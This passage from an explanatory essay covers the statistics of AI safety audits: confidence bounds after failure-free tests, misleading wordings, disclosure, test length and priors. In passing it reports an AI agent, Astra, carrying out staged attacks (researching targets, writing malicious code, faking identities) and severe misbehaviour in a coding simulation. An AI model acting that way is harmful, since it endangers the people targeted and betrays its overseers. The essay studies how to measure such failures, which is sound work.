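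Car and aircraft standards set how much checking each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers of the most advanced AI have no such standard and must decide for themselves how much checking is enough. They also knew of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in a safety case.

### Three correct ways to report a clean audit

The example audit, with 3,000 cases and no failures, supports three different statements. An auditor can report how often her method succeeds:

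> We tested the system on 3,000 randomly chosen cases and found no failures. The 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.0998%. If the cases are independent and our grading is correct, our method gives a bound at or above the true rate in at least 95% of audits. The 95% is not the probability that this system's rate is below the bound.

She can also report the audit as a test of a claim about the system:

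> We reject the hypothesis that the system fails on 0.1% of uses or more at the 5% significance level. If the hypothesis were true, a test of 3,000 cases would end without a failure at most 4.97% of the time.

This version shows why the result is evidence against a high failure rate, and many readers may find it easier to follow than a statement about repeated audits. It holds only if the auditor chose the 0.1% and the 5% before the test.

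If she wants to give a probability about the system, she has to include the prior:

> Before the test, we considered it 50% likely that the system fails on at most 0.01% of uses, for the reasons in the appendix. We assumed nothing else about the failure rate. After 3,000 cases without a failure, there is at least a 93.7% probability that the failure rate is 0.1% or lower.

An auditor with a uniform prior could write 95.0% instead, but she would have to defend that prior.

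Small changes in wording turn these statements into false or unsupported ones:

| Wording | Error |
|---|---|
| "There is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.1%." | The 95% is the success rate of the method. A probability about this system needs a prior. |
| "The chance that the failure rate is 0.1% or more is under 5%." | Under 5% is the chance of a clean test if the rate is that high, which is a different quantity. |
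| "The failure rate is 0%." | That is the rate in the sample. A system that fails on 0.05% of uses passes this test 22% of the time. |
| "The system fails on at most 0.1% of uses." | Without the confidence level, the bound looks like a proven maximum. |
| "If we repeated the audit, we would see a rate below 0.1% in 95% of cases." | The 95% concerns the bound, not the observed rate. If θ is just under 0.0998%, only 42% of repeats would show fewer than three failures. |
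| "The system is 99.9% safe." | The audit covered one type of failure in one kind of use, and the 0.1% is a bound, not a measured rate. |

"We are 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%" is harder to classify. A statistician may use it as shorthand for the first correct version, but the surveys of researchers suggest that many readers will take it as a probability about the system. A report that uses the phrase should explain it in the next sentence.

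The auditor also has to choose the confidence level in advance. The same clean audit gives a bound of 0.153% with 99% confidence, 0.0998% with 95% and 0.023% with 50%. All three are correct, so a company that could choose the level afterwards might advertise the 0.023% bound and disclose the 50% confidence level only in a footnote.

### What to disclose with the number

No wording helps if readers can't tell what the auditors did. For an invented medical chatbot, the minimum might look like this:

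| Item | Entry in the audit report |
|---|---|
| Failure definition | Advice that two doctors consider likely to cause serious injury, counted per conversation |
| Sampling frame | A random sample of all users' opening questions in May, one conversation for each |
| Stopping rule | 3,000 conversations, set in advance, with no failures allowed |
| Earlier attempts | None by us or, according to the company, by anyone else |
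| Grader accuracy | The automated grader caught 30 of 30 known failures, and doctors reviewed everything it flagged |
| System version | Model, instructions, tools, filters and settings as of 1 June |

A reader can use these entries to adjust the bound. The grader's record, for example, gives the 0.139% bound that allows for missed failures.

Auditors should define failure before anyone sees the results, because otherwise they could choose the rate by choosing which stage of an attack counts as failure. Souly and colleagues read transcripts after the test to divide Astra's attacks into stages, from researching a target and writing the malicious code to creating a fake identity and delivering the code. That is sensible when testers are exploring new behaviour, but the 29% applies only to the last stage, and counting every fake identity as a failure would give a higher rate.

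The version entry should include limits on how long the system may run. Souly and colleagues stopped each run after 200 turns. They describe their rates as lower bounds because some runs had got no further than trying to create a fake account. AISI has also found that raising the limit on computing power changes what agents can do in its tests. An audit with a tight limit may miss failures that appear when customers let the system run longer.

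AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves money, but an auditor who uses the results to decide when to stop should report that stopping rule and use a bound that remains valid under it.

Audits should also report a figure for grader accuracy. In the Astra test, language models judged the transcripts, and researchers refined the judges' instructions and checked their work. Those checks give some reassurance, but to correct the reported failure rate for grading errors, readers need to know what share of known failures the judges caught. AISI published a statistical framework for assessing such judges in 2025.

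Mistakes will still happen, so reports need dates and a record of changes. OpenAI's card has such a record. In September 2026, for example, the company corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests after finding that it had run them with the wrong configuration.

### Planning a test that good systems can pass

The 3,000-case test protects users from bad systems, but it also rejects many good ones. A system with a failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once during the test and therefore failing the audit. Auditors can lower that chance by planning a longer test that allows some failures.

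To find the length, they choose how many failures to allow and look for the smallest number of cases at which a system with a θ of 0.1% would pass no more than 5% of the time. For one failure, the condition is

0.999^n + n × 0.001 × 0.999^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

which requires about 4,740 cases. Every test in this table supports the same claim, a failure rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence:

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if θ = 0.01% | If θ = 0.02% | If θ = 0.05% |
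|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 92% | 75% | 31% |
| 2 | 6,290 | 97% | 87% | 39% |
| 5 | 10,510 | 99.9% | 98% | 57% |

Allowing one failure adds 1,740 cases and reduces a very good system's risk of rejection from 26% to 8%. If each case costs little to run and grade, the extra cases are probably cheaper than unnecessary repairs and a second audit.

A system whose failure rate is only slightly below the limit needs a far longer test. If engineers expect a failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, and want at least an 80% chance of passing, the auditors need about 19,400 cases and should allow up to 12 failures. The owner may prefer to improve the system before testing it.

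The auditors must choose a row of the table before they start, and they can't move down the table after finding a failure. They can plan in advance to use two rows as stages, but then each stage needs a stricter threshold.

A plan that allows failures also needs a rule for what happens when one occurs. A system can meet the statistical requirement for approval with one failure in 4,740, but an official may reasonably refuse to approve a medical chatbot if that failure would have killed someone. In that case, severe failures need their own definition and a separate limit of zero.

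### From a percentage to a number of failures

Rates well below 1% are hard to picture, so a count at the scale of real use is often clearer. A failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures per million uses on average. Auditors can therefore say, with 95% confidence based on the clean audit, that the expected number of failures is at most about 1,000 per million uses.

The actual number of failures varies around the expected number. If θ is exactly 0.1% and uses are independent, the count will be between about 940 and 1,060 in 95% of such periods. If failures come in bursts, the average stays the same but the count varies more. Broadwater proposes converting failure rates into expected incidents in this way so that companies can compare models at the volume they plan to run.

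The figure of 1,000 failures per million uses is an upper bound, not a forecast, and the clean audit is also consistent with no failures. A forecast requires a prior. If an assessor treats all failure rates as equally likely before the test, the expected failure rate after it is 333 per million uses. With the Jeffreys prior, it is 167. A report could give the range from 0 to 1,000 and leave any single forecast to someone who is willing to state a prior.

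OpenAI describes severe misbehaviour in its coding simulation as very rare overall, at 0.063%. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags, or about 830 at the 95% upper bound. The company cautions that its staff's tasks differ from those of outside customers, so these figures are not forecasts for the public product. But these counts give a manager a better idea of how many people she would need to investigate flags.

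A user's risk also grows with each use. If θ is 0.1%, someone who uses the system 500 times a year has a 39% chance of at least one failure, assuming failures are as common for them as for other users. That hardly matters if the failure is a wrong opening time, but if it is dangerous medical advice, the official may decide that 0.1% is too high a limit.

### Should the decision-maker get a plain probability?

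The strongest reason to give the official a probability is that her decision depends on one. Suppose she thinks approving a system that breaks the limit is 20 times as bad as delaying one that meets it. She should then approve only if the probability that the system meets the limit is above 20/21, or 95.2%. If she was 50% sure before the audit that the failure rate was at most 0.01%, the clean audit guarantees only that this probability is at least 93.7%, so she should ask for more tests. If she was 90% sure, the probability is at least 99.3%, and she can approve. The success rate of the auditors' method is at least 95% in both cases, so she can't use it to decide between approving the system and asking for more tests.

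If an audit leaves out the probability that the failure rate is below the bound, many readers may treat the 95% confidence level as that probability. Barrett and colleagues add that stating a probability could help a company decide when it has done enough safety work. The main argument against stating one is that it depends on a prior, and the company has an interest in choosing an optimistic prior, which would raise the probability but not the confidence level.

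The procedure's success rate is probably enough for a regulator who applies one rule to a whole industry. Asking every company for a prior would start a dispute at every audit, and the companies with the most confident engineers would get the shortest tests.

An official deciding about one system needs both figures, preferably from different people. The auditors can report the counts, the bound and what the 95% means. Someone who doesn't work for the company can then state a prior, give the evidence for it and calculate the probability. Barrett and colleagues recommend using pictures more than text to show confidence to executives, who may have little technical background. Here, a single curve plotting the resulting probability against prior confidence would be enough, and the official could find her own prior on it before accepting anyone else's.
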